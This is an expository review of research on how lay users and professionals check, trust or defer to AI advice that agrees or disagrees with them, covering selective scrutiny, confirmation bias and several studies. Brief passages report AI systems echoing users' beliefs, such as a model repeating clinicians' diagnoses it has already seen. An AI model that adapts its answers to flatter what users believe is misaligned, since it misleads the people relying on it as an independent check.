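With these accuracies, 72 shared errors correspond to a correlation of only about 0.07 between the user's errors and the AI's. The correlation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* was about six times as high. So for a loss of 10 and a cost of 1, ignoring agreements is justified only if the errors are almost independent.

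A user with time for only a few checks should usually start with the answers that contradict their beliefs, since the AI is wrong more often on those. This order stops helping once the user and the AI share about 167 errors, because an agreeing answer is then as likely to be wrong as a contradicting one. To share that many, the AI would have to repeat most of the user's mistakes, which is most plausible for a model that adapts its answers to what the user believes.

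The user can't easily notice this. As the user and the AI share more errors, they disagree less often, so a user who sees 260 disagreements where there might have been 380 could easily conclude that the AI is better than it is.

The calculation also assumes that checks are impartial, but a person can be right to check the answers they disagree with and still check them badly. A 90% catch rate is plausible for someone who reads the rule on the housing authority's website, but not for someone who searches their memory for reasons to reject the answer, as Edwards and Smith's students seem to have done.

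### Kelly's defence of selective scrutiny

Philosophers have argued about a harder version of the problem, in which uneven scrutiny changes what people believe. They start from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and the two sides ended up further apart, an effect called belief polarization.

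The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), asks whether people who respond like this are being unreasonable. They would be if they were dogmatists who reasoned, "I believe that the death penalty deters murder, so any evidence against it must be misleading, so I can ignore it." If such a person consulted two equally reliable experts who disagreed, they would believe whichever one they saw first, even if they chose that one because the office was closer. Kelly takes it as a principle that the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe.

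But the people in these experiments pay more attention to opposing evidence, and the flaws they find are often real. Kelly distinguishes this scrutiny from dogmatism with the example of Cebes, who in Plato's dialogue hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. Cebes is a dogmatist if he rejects the argument merely because he disbelieves its conclusion. But if his disbelief leads him to examine the argument closely and he discovers that it uses a word in two senses, he has a good reason to reject it. The flaw would be just as serious if a believer had found it. Likewise, a user who distrusts a chatbot's answer and discovers that the cited source contradicts it has found a real problem, regardless of their motive for checking.

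Kelly describes a subtler effect. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A person who believes in deterrence will accept that as the explanation and look no further. A person who doesn't believe in it will look for another explanation, and may find a good one. How strongly evidence supports a theory depends partly on what other explanations a person knows of, so the sceptic is right to be less impressed. Over the years, each of them finds more alternatives to the other's explanations than to their own.

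This seems to bring back the problem of order, since whichever belief comes first shapes what a person finds later. Kelly replies that the two people no longer have the same evidence. They have seen the same data, but they know of different flaws and explanations, and each may be responding reasonably to what they know.

Kelly treats how long to spend examining an argument as a practical question. Someone with a plane to catch can reasonably leave an argument unexamined. Scientists examine results that conflict with an accepted theory more closely than results that fit it, and few people consider this unreasonable.

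*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) points out that Kelly bases his view on a comparison between selective scrutiny and dogmatism. This comparison favors selective scrutiny, because almost any habit looks reasonable next to refusing to consider the evidence. A more demanding comparison would be with someone who examines both sides equally hard.

*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) challenges the argument that it is rational to be more sceptical of a claim that contradicts a large body of evidence. In four studies, people were also more willing to count weak material, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it supported what they preferred to believe. Extra care with surprising claims can't explain this. A source arguably looks more reliable when it says something you have good reason to think true, but an anecdote remains weak evidence even then.

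### Dorst's word puzzles

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) defends a bolder claim than Kelly's, that people can rationally take a series of steps while knowing in advance which way those steps will push their opinions.

Dorst's argument begins with a word puzzle. You see a string of letters with some gaps and have to judge whether any word fits. If you find a word, you know the answer, but if you don't, there may be no word or you may have missed it. It is then hard to say how much less confident you should be that a word fits. Dorst calls evidence like this ambiguous.

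Suppose that half the strings have a solution and that you find half of those solutions. On standard theories of rational belief, finding nothing should lower your confidence to one third, because a third of the strings that defeat you do have a solution. Your average confidence over many strings is then

¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½,

exactly where you began. This is true in general on the standard theories. If you could foresee that the evidence would make you more confident, you should be more confident already.

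Dorst's view is that some failures should lower your confidence and others should raise it. A string with a hidden solution may look like a word even though you can't find which. In the model, the rational confidence after a failure is two thirds when there is a solution and one third when there isn't, but you can't be sure which response your evidence calls for. The average rises to

¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ ≈ 0.58.

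At first, you think it no more likely than not that more than half of the strings have solutions. But you can predict that, after enough strings, you will become confident that more than half do, even though you expect each step to make you more accurate.

Dorst also tested this on people. A coin toss decided whether each string had a solution. Heads meant it did for one group, and tails meant it did for the other. After four strings, the groups' average confidence in heads differed by about 21 percentage points (95% interval: 16 to 27). The gap was smaller when the evidence was unambiguous.

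Looking for a flaw in an argument is a similar kind of search, because you know a flaw is there once you find it but may have missed one if you don't. Someone whose beliefs make them better at spotting flaws in one side's arguments will gradually move towards the other side, even if every search was a good idea.

The model shows that predictable polarization needn't come from stupidity or bad faith, but it assumes that the solver forgets each string as she goes, and that each step need only improve her accuracy on the question she cares about, which here is how the puzzles turned out. Dorst suspects that polarization would disappear if each step also had to improve her judgement of which opinions are rational. A critic can reasonably say that she ought to care about that too.

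If she now thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true but is 90% sure she will end up 90% confident in it, she must also expect that confidence to be misplaced almost half the time.

There also seems to be a simpler objection. If she has found words for 25 of 100 strings and knows that she usually finds half of the solutions, she can estimate that about 50 strings had a solution, even if she doesn't remember the strings.

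### Should people discount what uneven scrutiny finds?

Kelly and Dorst disagree about what to do once you know your scrutiny has been uneven. Dorst's solver cannot rationally reduce her confidence, because she should expect any change to her view of an individual string to make her less accurate. Kelly thinks people who know about the mechanism should become less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured.

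He compares it to hearing about a man named Leopold from a single acquaintance who passes on only the bad news. You can't be blamed for thinking badly of Leopold until you learn that the acquaintance has been leaving out the good news, but then you have to allow for it. With selective scrutiny, you do the filtering yourself, so if anything you have less excuse for not allowing for it.

Kelly's argument is stronger, at least for someone using an AI to research a question. Suppose the AI gives you ten studies, five supporting your view and five opposing it. You check only the opposing studies and find serious flaws in two, which leaves five against three in your favour. If the supporting studies are equally prone to flaws, you would probably have ruled out two of those as well had you checked them, leaving three against three.

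The two flaws you found are as real as the one Cebes found, so you don't have to doubt them, but the score needs correcting. If you have no time to check the supporting studies, you can still assume that about two of them would have failed the check.

Lord, Ross and Lepper thought it could be reasonable to give more credit to studies that fit a well-supported belief. If your belief is true, the studies supporting it may well be sounder, and a smaller correction would then be appropriate. But it would be a mistake to excuse those studies from scrutiny because of your belief and then treat them as further support for it, because that counts the same evidence twice.

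People may not make the correction, however. Dorst cites evidence that those who know about these biases are still subject to them. Jettinghoff found a self-serving bias in people who approved of letting social and emotional considerations influence factual beliefs, but not in people who disapproved. Yet even participants committed to following the evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral reason to want its conclusion to be true.

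## What ordinary users do when an AI contradicts them

People almost never change an answer that an AI has agreed with. In the symptom-checker experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of trials where it agreed.

Each of the 81 participants judged eight cases, with three diagnoses to choose from, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after the AI's advice. A recorded voice recommended a diagnosis and gave a short reason, for example that the symptoms had started right after a large meal. The researchers scripted a recommendation for every diagnosis, so the AI could agree with the participant in four cases and contradict them in the other four, whatever they chose.

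People took an average of 6.0 seconds to make their final choice after a contradiction, compared with 2.7 seconds after agreement, timed from the end of the recording. Average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 after agreement, but hardly fell after contradiction, from 4.42 to 4.34.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a humanlike voice changes any of this. Participants heard half of the recommendations in an expressive voice with audible breaths and the occasional "ähm" (the experiment was in German), and half in a flat, mechanical one. They noticed the difference, but it had no detectable effect on their choices, confidence or speed. The voice could still affect choices, because the estimate for them is very imprecise: very few people changed their diagnosis after the AI agreed with them.

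If the user in the example with 1,000 questions switched to the AI's answer in 45.7% of the 380 disagreements, regardless of who was right, they would finish with about 746 right answers. Always overriding the AI would give 700, and always switching would give 800. If the user also had a 1.2% chance of revising an answer the AI agreed with, they would revise on average fewer than one of their answers to the 60 questions both got wrong.

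Nobody can say whether the participants were right to switch. The researchers aren't doctors and didn't treat any of the diagnoses as correct, and the participants had no information about how accurate the AI was. The participants also had little reason to defend their own answers, since each had only just guessed at a stranger's illness, with confidence slightly above the middle of the scale. Someone who has worried about their own symptoms for a week might respond quite differently.

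### Is this confirmation bias?

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference to the AI alone could explain the switching. They base their case for confirmation bias on response times and the uneven change in confidence, which they don't think deference can explain.

The argument from confidence leaves out that people who switch are rating a different diagnosis the second time, the AI's instead of their own. Suppose a participant is 60% sure of her diagnosis and thinks the other two are equally likely. She believes the AI is right 75% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick either wrong option.

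If the AI contradicts her, she should multiply the starting probability of each diagnosis by the chance that the AI would recommend what it did if that diagnosis were correct. This gives 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 for her own diagnosis, 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for the AI's and 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 for the third. Scaled to total 100%, these become 30%, 60% and 10%. If the AI agrees with her, the same calculation raises the probability of her own diagnosis to 90%.

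| | Her first diagnosis | Second diagnosis | Third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI speaks | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| AI recommends her diagnosis | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| AI recommends the second diagnosis | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Suppose a participant is 60% sure of her first diagnosis. Her confidence in it rises by 30 points if the AI agrees and falls by 30 points if the AI contradicts her, so she has no confirmation bias. But after a contradiction she switches to a new diagnosis and reports being 60% sure of that one. Her ratings would show a large rise after agreement and no change after contradiction, which is close to what the experiment found. Participants who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

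The researchers partly dealt with this problem by repeating the analysis on the trials in which people kept their first diagnosis, and the gap between agreement and contradiction was about the same size. People who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost 0.36 points of confidence, much less than the 0.96 points that people gained after agreement.

But the people who hold out probably include many who distrust the AI, and its advice shouldn't move them much in either direction. The analysis compares them with everyone who heard the AI agree, including people who trusted it. It would be fairer to look only at the participants who never switched, roughly a fifth of the sample, and compare each person's gains with their losses. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can do this, although a sample of about 17 people would give only a rough answer.

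The response times are weaker evidence. Even an unbiased person would take longer after a contradiction than after agreement, because they would have to choose between two diagnoses. The extra seconds are a sign that people scrutinized the contradiction, but the experiment didn't allow them to check it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that lay people who can't check an AI defer to it in nearly half of disagreements, at least when they have no strong opinion. It is much weaker evidence that they favour answers that confirm their beliefs.

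### Measuring belief in the same claim twice

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with the confidence ratings by having people rate each statement before and after reading an AI's response. The 304 participants, all in the United States, each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. They used a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), which they couldn't leave at 50.

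On opinions, the AI agreed with participants half the time. On factual claims, it was always right, though participants didn't know this, and it matched their first judgement in 63.3% of trials. Overall, it contradicted them in about 43% of trials.

Participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of all trials, nearly half of those in which it contradicted them. The symptom-checker experiment found a similar rate. In another 9.0% of all trials, participants kept their own side but became less sure of it. So contradiction moved people towards the AI about 70% of the time, whereas agreement made them surer only about half the time.

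Other things being equal, participants' beliefs also shifted about 25 points more towards the AI's position when they thought it disagreed with them than when they thought it agreed. If people simply dismissed contradictions, one would expect the opposite. Part of the reason for the larger shift is that people who disagreed with the AI had more room to move. A person who starts at 80 can go up by only 20 points but down by 80. The result doesn't rule out confirmation bias, because a completely unbiased person might have moved further still.

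People who felt strongly about a claim at the start were less likely to switch. This could reflect stubbornness or good sense, since someone with better grounds for a belief should need more evidence to give it up.

On the factual claims, participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Adopting all of the AI's answers would have raised it to 100%, so their remaining errors all came from not accepting its answers. Because the AI made no factual errors, the experiment can't show how often people would have accepted a wrong answer.

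Answers with more facts, statistics and named sources produced more switching. Wu and colleagues measured what people believed, not whether they checked the answers, so the sources may well have persuaded people who never looked at them. A neutral tone also produced more switching than a hesitant one, but words like "undoubtedly" had no such effect.

Participants misread which side the AI was on in about one trial in ten. Their beliefs moved away from its actual position in 19.3% of trials, but away from the position they thought it had taken in only 12.2%. An answer that the researchers count as contradicting a user may therefore look like agreement to the user, who then has no special reason to check it.

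### Opening sources on the other side of a debate

*Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct evidence on checking. In its main study, researchers observed 21 people, nearly all with advanced technical training, using answer engines, which are AI systems that search the web and write an answer with citations. Each person used Perplexity, Bing Copilot or You Chat.

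Participants first said how far they agreed with statements about public controversies, such as whether zoos should exist. The researchers then gave them a question to ask on each issue where they had taken a side, alternating between supportive and opposing questions. For example, a person who supported zoos might have to ask "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?"

| Average number of sources | Question on the participant's side | Question on the opposing side |
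|---|---|---|
| Hovered over | 1.08 | 2.95 |
| Clicked | 0.48 | 1.72 |

Participants clicked about 3.6 times as many sources when the question went against their views. The contradiction was in the question they asked, so they knew about it before they saw an answer. The answers usually took the same side as the question. In a separate test, between 50% and 80% of the engines' answers to debate questions gave only one side. A zoo supporter who asked why zoos shouldn't exist would probably have read a case against zoos.

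These figures fit the idea that people check contradicting answers more, but participants could have had other reasons for opening those sources. A supporter of zoos probably already knows the usual arguments for them and may click on the arguments against because they are new. People also cannot look up whether zoos should exist, although they can check the individual facts in an answer.

The setting probably also increased the number of clicks, because a researcher watched each session by video, asked participants to think aloud and encouraged them to open links. Even so, one participant admitted that they only noticed whether an answer had a source: "That's it. I don't verify it." Outside a study, people also choose their own questions, and few supporters of zoos are likely to ask why zoos shouldn't exist.

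### When the AI is the fact-checker

People also use AI to check claims they have seen elsewhere. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 40 political headlines. Half were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. For each headline, 524 of the participants could choose whether to see a fact check by ChatGPT. They chose before seeing its verdict, so their choice couldn't have depended on whether it agreed with them.

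On average, these participants looked at slightly more than half of the fact checks, but few people were near that average. About half looked at nearly all of them, with an average of 36.7 out of 40, while the rest averaged only 7.5. They chose fact checks about equally often for true and false headlines. This is much like the fixed habits in Yazan and colleagues' browser logs.

Participants who judged whether headlines were true were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false when they had chosen to see the fact check than when they hadn't. The fact checks themselves probably didn't cause this difference, because participants who had to view them showed no comparable rise in belief.

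DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people had already made up their minds and opened the fact checks to confirm their opinion or to see whether the AI was wrong. Those who opened nearly every fact check may also have been more credulous from the start. Or people may have skipped the fact check when a headline seemed obviously false. They would then be checking the claims they were inclined to believe, which is the opposite of checking only what contradicts them.

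ChatGPT recognised only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true when the researchers collected its verdicts in January 2023. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people's choice to check than about how well AI fact-checking works today.

In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a correction. Participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An automated fact-checker then told them that gun ownership hadn't changed, which was unwelcome to supporters of gun control.

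In the larger of two experiments, with 1,072 people, participants with more liberal and pro-gun-control views still believed the claim more after the correction than other participants did. Their views made more difference when the researchers described the fact-checker as less accurate. For each one-point step towards gun control on a seven-point scale, belief in the claim was 0.43 points higher when the stated accuracy was 67% and 0.28 points higher when it was 97%.

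Supporters of gun control probably already found the claim more believable, so they would still have believed it more after the correction even if it had moved everyone by the same amount. The result therefore need not mean that they resisted an unwelcome correction. Every group in the experiment received a correction, but Amaddio and colleagues cite their own earlier data on about 1,500 people who received none. Among those people, attitudes to gun control had a correlation of 0.44 with belief in the claim. After a correction, the correlation was 0.34 with the less accurate fact-checker and 0.23 with the more accurate one. This comparison is across separate studies, but it suggests that the corrections weakened the influence of people's prior beliefs.

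Supporters of gun control also rated the fact-checker as less reliable, especially when it was supposedly only 67% accurate. This may be bias, but Amaddio and colleagues point out that it could also be reasonable. A person who knows something about guns and nothing about the fact-checker can use what they know about guns to judge it. But someone who rates the fact-checker as less reliable because it contradicted a belief can't then count that low rating as further evidence for the belief.

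**Chatbots with political leanings.** *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent …* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans. The researchers built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one told to search left-leaning news outlets and reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other told to do the same for the right. Participants rated how much they trusted a headline, asked a chatbot about it and rated it again.

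Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. This difference made the change in trust smaller only for true headlines that were also far from the participant's politics. Participants also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or couldn't reach a verdict.

A chatbot with opposing politics may still agree with the user. For example, a left-leaning chatbot may tell a conservative that a headline she already believed is true. The experiments are therefore better evidence about distrust of a source than about resistance to an unwelcome answer. They also can't show which headlines people would have chosen to check, because participants had to question the chatbot about every one.

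Still, neither set of experiments suggests that people routinely ignore an AI that tells them something unwelcome. The greater danger may be that they accept what it says without checking further, as He and colleagues' participants seem to have done when the chatbot was wrong.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies both randomised whether the AI agreed with a person's belief and recorded whether the person then checked its answer, but each provides some of the evidence that such a test would. The symptom-checker experiment shows how often people accept a contradiction when they can't check it, and its response times are a rough measure of scrutiny. Wu and colleagues show how far beliefs move. The clicks that Venkit and colleagues counted are the closest thing to a measure of selective checking, but they come from 21 people asking questions that somebody else had chosen.

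A direct test could combine two existing designs. Participants would answer a factual question and rate their confidence, as in the symptom-checker experiment. Software would then decide at random whether the AI agreed with them, and a browser log like Yazan and colleagues' would record every page they opened before giving their final answer. The AI would need to be right equally often when it agreed with participants and when it contradicted them. Otherwise they might learn during the experiment to check contradictions.

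The test would need many people and many questions, because only about a quarter of Yazan and colleagues' participants varied their checking from one question to the next. If contradiction made such people check 40 percentage points more often and had no effect on anyone else, the average rate of checking would rise by only about 11 points.

Data already published by DeVerna and colleagues would allow a partial test of selective verification. The researchers recorded which headlines each person chose to fact-check and which party that person favoured. They report how often people chose to fact-check true and false headlines, but not how often they chose to fact-check headlines that favoured their own party or the other one.

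## What professionals do when an AI contradicts them

Professionals, like lay users, trust an AI more when it agrees with them. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health professionals and psychology students a patient's case and a mock AI's triage advice on how urgently the patient needed care and what kind. Participants trusted the advice more when it matched their own initial diagnosis, and said they were more likely to accept it. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted them.

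Police officers behaved much the same way. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, showed 124 Dutch officers reports of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI predicted the offender's escape routes and recommended one of two locations, and the officer chose which to cover. The recommendation either fitted or contradicted the officer's professional judgement, and some recommendations came with a short explanation. Across 294 decisions, officers trusted and followed the recommendations that fitted their judgement. The explanations had no effect on trust.

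Both results are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because people can agree with an AI without relying on it, and can reasonably trust advice less when it conflicts with what they know. To find out whether an AI's agreement itself influences people's decisions, researchers need to compare people who have an AI with people making the same decisions without one.

### Hiring and lending with and without an AI

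Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues made this comparison with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Before seeing any applicants, the professionals said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured. For example, 60% preferred Germans to Italians. They then made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an arithmetic task, or on how much money that applicant had paid back in a lending game.

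One group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. All three groups tended equally strongly to choose the type of applicant they had said they preferred.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. Both statements can be true even if professionals didn't trust the AI selectively. Someone who prefers German applicants will often agree with an AI whose recommendations favor them, even if she never looks at its advice. The group without an AI gives reason to doubt that selective trust played a part.

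Two features of the study limit what this negative result shows. The professionals recorded general preferences, not a judgement on each pair of applicants, so the researchers couldn't see how anyone responded to a particular contradiction. The professionals also took little notice of the AI, which left little room for them to follow it selectively. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

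The advice did have some effect. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women, those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women.

### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice more readily when it fits one's expectations or stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* by asking people in the Netherlands to act as a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation.

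Most participants believed the written evaluation over the score. In the first two experiments, with 1,509 citizens in total, 11.1% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants. These similar rates show no sign of automation bias.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's name. The lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. The third experiment repeated this with 1,345 civil servants. The analysis of names included only participants of Dutch descent: 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.

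| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, all | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, all | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Citizens were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, as selective adherence predicts, but the evidence is thin. The overall difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04), though the researchers had committed to the direction in advance. Most of the difference comes from people who thought consultants had produced the score. When the score was attributed to an algorithm, the difference was one percentage point. The contrast between the two kinds of advice could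 be due to chance, but the experiment offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

Civil servants showed the reverse pattern. They were less likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name, and less likely to act on an algorithm's score than on a consultant's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most likely reason is a scandal that had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks earlier. The tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to choose which childcare-benefit claims to investigate, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

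The civil servants may have become more careful about discrimination, or may have wanted to look careful because the survey panel had links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that professional training explains the result, because other researchers have often found discrimination among trained officials. They also cite a study of Kentucky court records, in which judges more often accepted low risk scores for white defendants and overrode similar scores for black defendants. The experiments rely on a stereotype common in the Netherlands and do not measure what each participant believed about Moroccan-Dutch teachers, so they are a less direct test than one that starts from a person's own judgement.

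### False confirmation among pathologists

Agreement may do the most harm when the professional and the AI are both wrong. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Pathologists routinely make this estimate because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample has too few tumour cells.

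The experts first recorded their estimates alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images along with estimates from a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made many errors on the rest.

The researchers began with cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were all too high or all too low. In these cases, for every 10 points between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 6 points from the AI's.

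Rosbach and colleagues recognise that this doesn't establish a bias. Someone with no preference for agreement would produce the same pattern if they always moved 39% of the way towards the AI. They would finish 6.1 points from it if they started 10 points away, and 18.3 points from it if they started 30 away.

They therefore estimated how much weight the experts gave to their own first estimate and the AI's when the first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five points.

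| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Average share of the distance moved towards the AI | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when it was close to their own mistaken estimate, and they were more confident in the result, as we would expect from false confirmation. But the two columns aren't directly comparable, because for close advice the researchers kept only cases in which the AI was wrong in the same direction as the expert, while distant advice could be right. The weights in the first column are also uncertain, because when two estimates are only a few points apart, it is hard to tell which one the final estimate follows. The share of the distance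 moved, a simpler measure, barely differed.

The analysis also leaves out experts who began with a wrong estimate and ended with a right one, so it can't show how often the AI's agreement stopped someone from correcting a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study of ear infections by Rosenbacke that comes closer to showing this. Hardly any physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

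Time pressure seemed to weaken the confirmation bias, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected it to have the opposite effect. For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after three-quarters of that time. With the countdown, their final estimates were 5.6 points from the AI's for every 10 points of initial distance, compared with 6.5 points without it.

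The experts also moved further towards the AI in general when they were rushed, covering an average of 55% of the distance instead of 49%. Both findings may reflect the same change, because anyone who moves further towards the AI on every image will finish closer to it. The researchers repeated only their first analysis for the timed images, and that analysis can't separate a weaker bias from greater reliance. It is safer to conclude that hurried experts deferred more to the AI. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias was taking over.

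**Why agreement reassures.** It is usually reasonable to become more confident when a second opinion matches your own. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a clinician who learned that most colleagues would also have withheld fluids said that it "gives me a little reassurance". But a second opinion is worth much less if it copies the first. In the trial mentioned earlier, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an AI repeated all of a clinician's diagnoses far more often when it had already seen them. Yet 97% of clinicians said that its recommendations made them more confident when it had seen their diagnoses, about the same as the 96% who said so when it answered first.

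### How a doctor decides whether to look again

The studies described so far mainly measured what professionals chose, estimated or said they would accept after getting the advice. They contain little about how professionals scrutinize advice, which is easier to study while people are still deciding. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 68 novices (medical students or first-year doctors) and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud as they made diagnoses.

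Each participant decided whether three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. They judged one patient from a scan alone. For the other two, they also had a table of lung measurements and an AI's verdict, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The researchers told them the AI was 90% accurate. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so a participant who read them carefully could catch the AI's mistake.

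In the main experiment, 47 novices saw all the information at once, including the AI's verdict, and the researchers inferred the novices' first impressions from what they said. The other 21 novices and eight of the radiologists saw the verdict only after the rest of the information.

The doctor first forms an impression from the scan and the measurements. If the AI agrees, the doctor usually settles on the diagnosis with little further thought and feels more confident in it. Some novices skipped the first step and based their impression on the AI's answer, so they had no earlier impression for it to contradict.

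When an AI disagrees with them, doctors weigh how good they think they are at the task against how good they think the system is. If one belief is much stronger, they override the AI or switch to its answer without looking at the patient's data again. One novice had correctly decided that a patient had COPD, then noticed that the AI disagreed. She thought that she was no expert, said that in a real clinic she would ask one, and switched to the wrong answer.

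When neither belief wins, the doctor goes back to the data. What comes of this depends on what the doctor is looking for:

- Doctors who retraced their own reasoning tended to go over the same evidence and reach the same conclusion.
- Those who looked for signs that the AI was right could usually find some. One settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that let him accept the AI's verdict of no COPD.
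- Those who looked for a reason why the AI had gone wrong could find that too. One blamed a single lung-density value, although all the values supported the correct diagnosis.
- A few examined the case for both answers. Jussupow and colleagues found that this was the only response to contradiction that typically worked whether the AI was right or wrong.

So a contradiction can prompt real scrutiny and still leave the doctor no better informed. A doctor's confidence also isn't much of a guide to how good the scrutiny was. Doctors who explained away the AI's verdict were about as confident, on average, as those who weighed both sides (3.34 versus 3.30).

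The novices in the main experiment were right 77% of the time without the AI, 90% when its verdict was correct and 55% when it was incorrect. When the verdict was incorrect, 36 of the 44 novices in the analysis had the right first impression but only 24 gave the right final answer, so at least 12 abandoned a correct diagnosis. Jussupow and colleagues calculate that with an AI that really was 90% accurate, the novices would be right about 87% of the time, which is better than working alone but slightly worse than accepting every verdict.

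Rereading a scan comes close to checking, because the scan is evidence independent of the AI's answer. But participants couldn't order a test or consult anyone, and half of those who deferred to the AI wanted to ask a human expert. Cardiologists surveyed in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) most often said they would order further investigations if an AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease. Others would seek a second opinion or go through the patient's records, and only a few would do nothing.

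Ordering another test when the AI disagrees fully counts as checking, but the evidence that cardiologists do this is self-reported. To show that they check selectively, one would also need to know how often they order another test when the AI agrees with them.

### How much difference expertise makes

Experts override AI more often than beginners do. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), ear specialists and trainees made 1,300 diagnoses from images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. The recommendation differed from their initial diagnosis in 499 cases, and they accepted it in 79.2% of those.

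| | Disagreements with the AI | Accepted the AI's answer | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 65.8% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84.0% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 79.7% | 8 of 48 |

The professors rejected the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements, roughly twice as often as the senior residents, but they were no more likely to be right when they did. In all three groups, most rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. When clinicians accepted the AI's answer, they were right 95.9% of the time. With an AI this accurate, the professors would probably have done better by accepting its answers more often.

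*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports a similar problem with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners went against a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Non-experts were more likely than experts to use a correct suggestion to fix a mistake.

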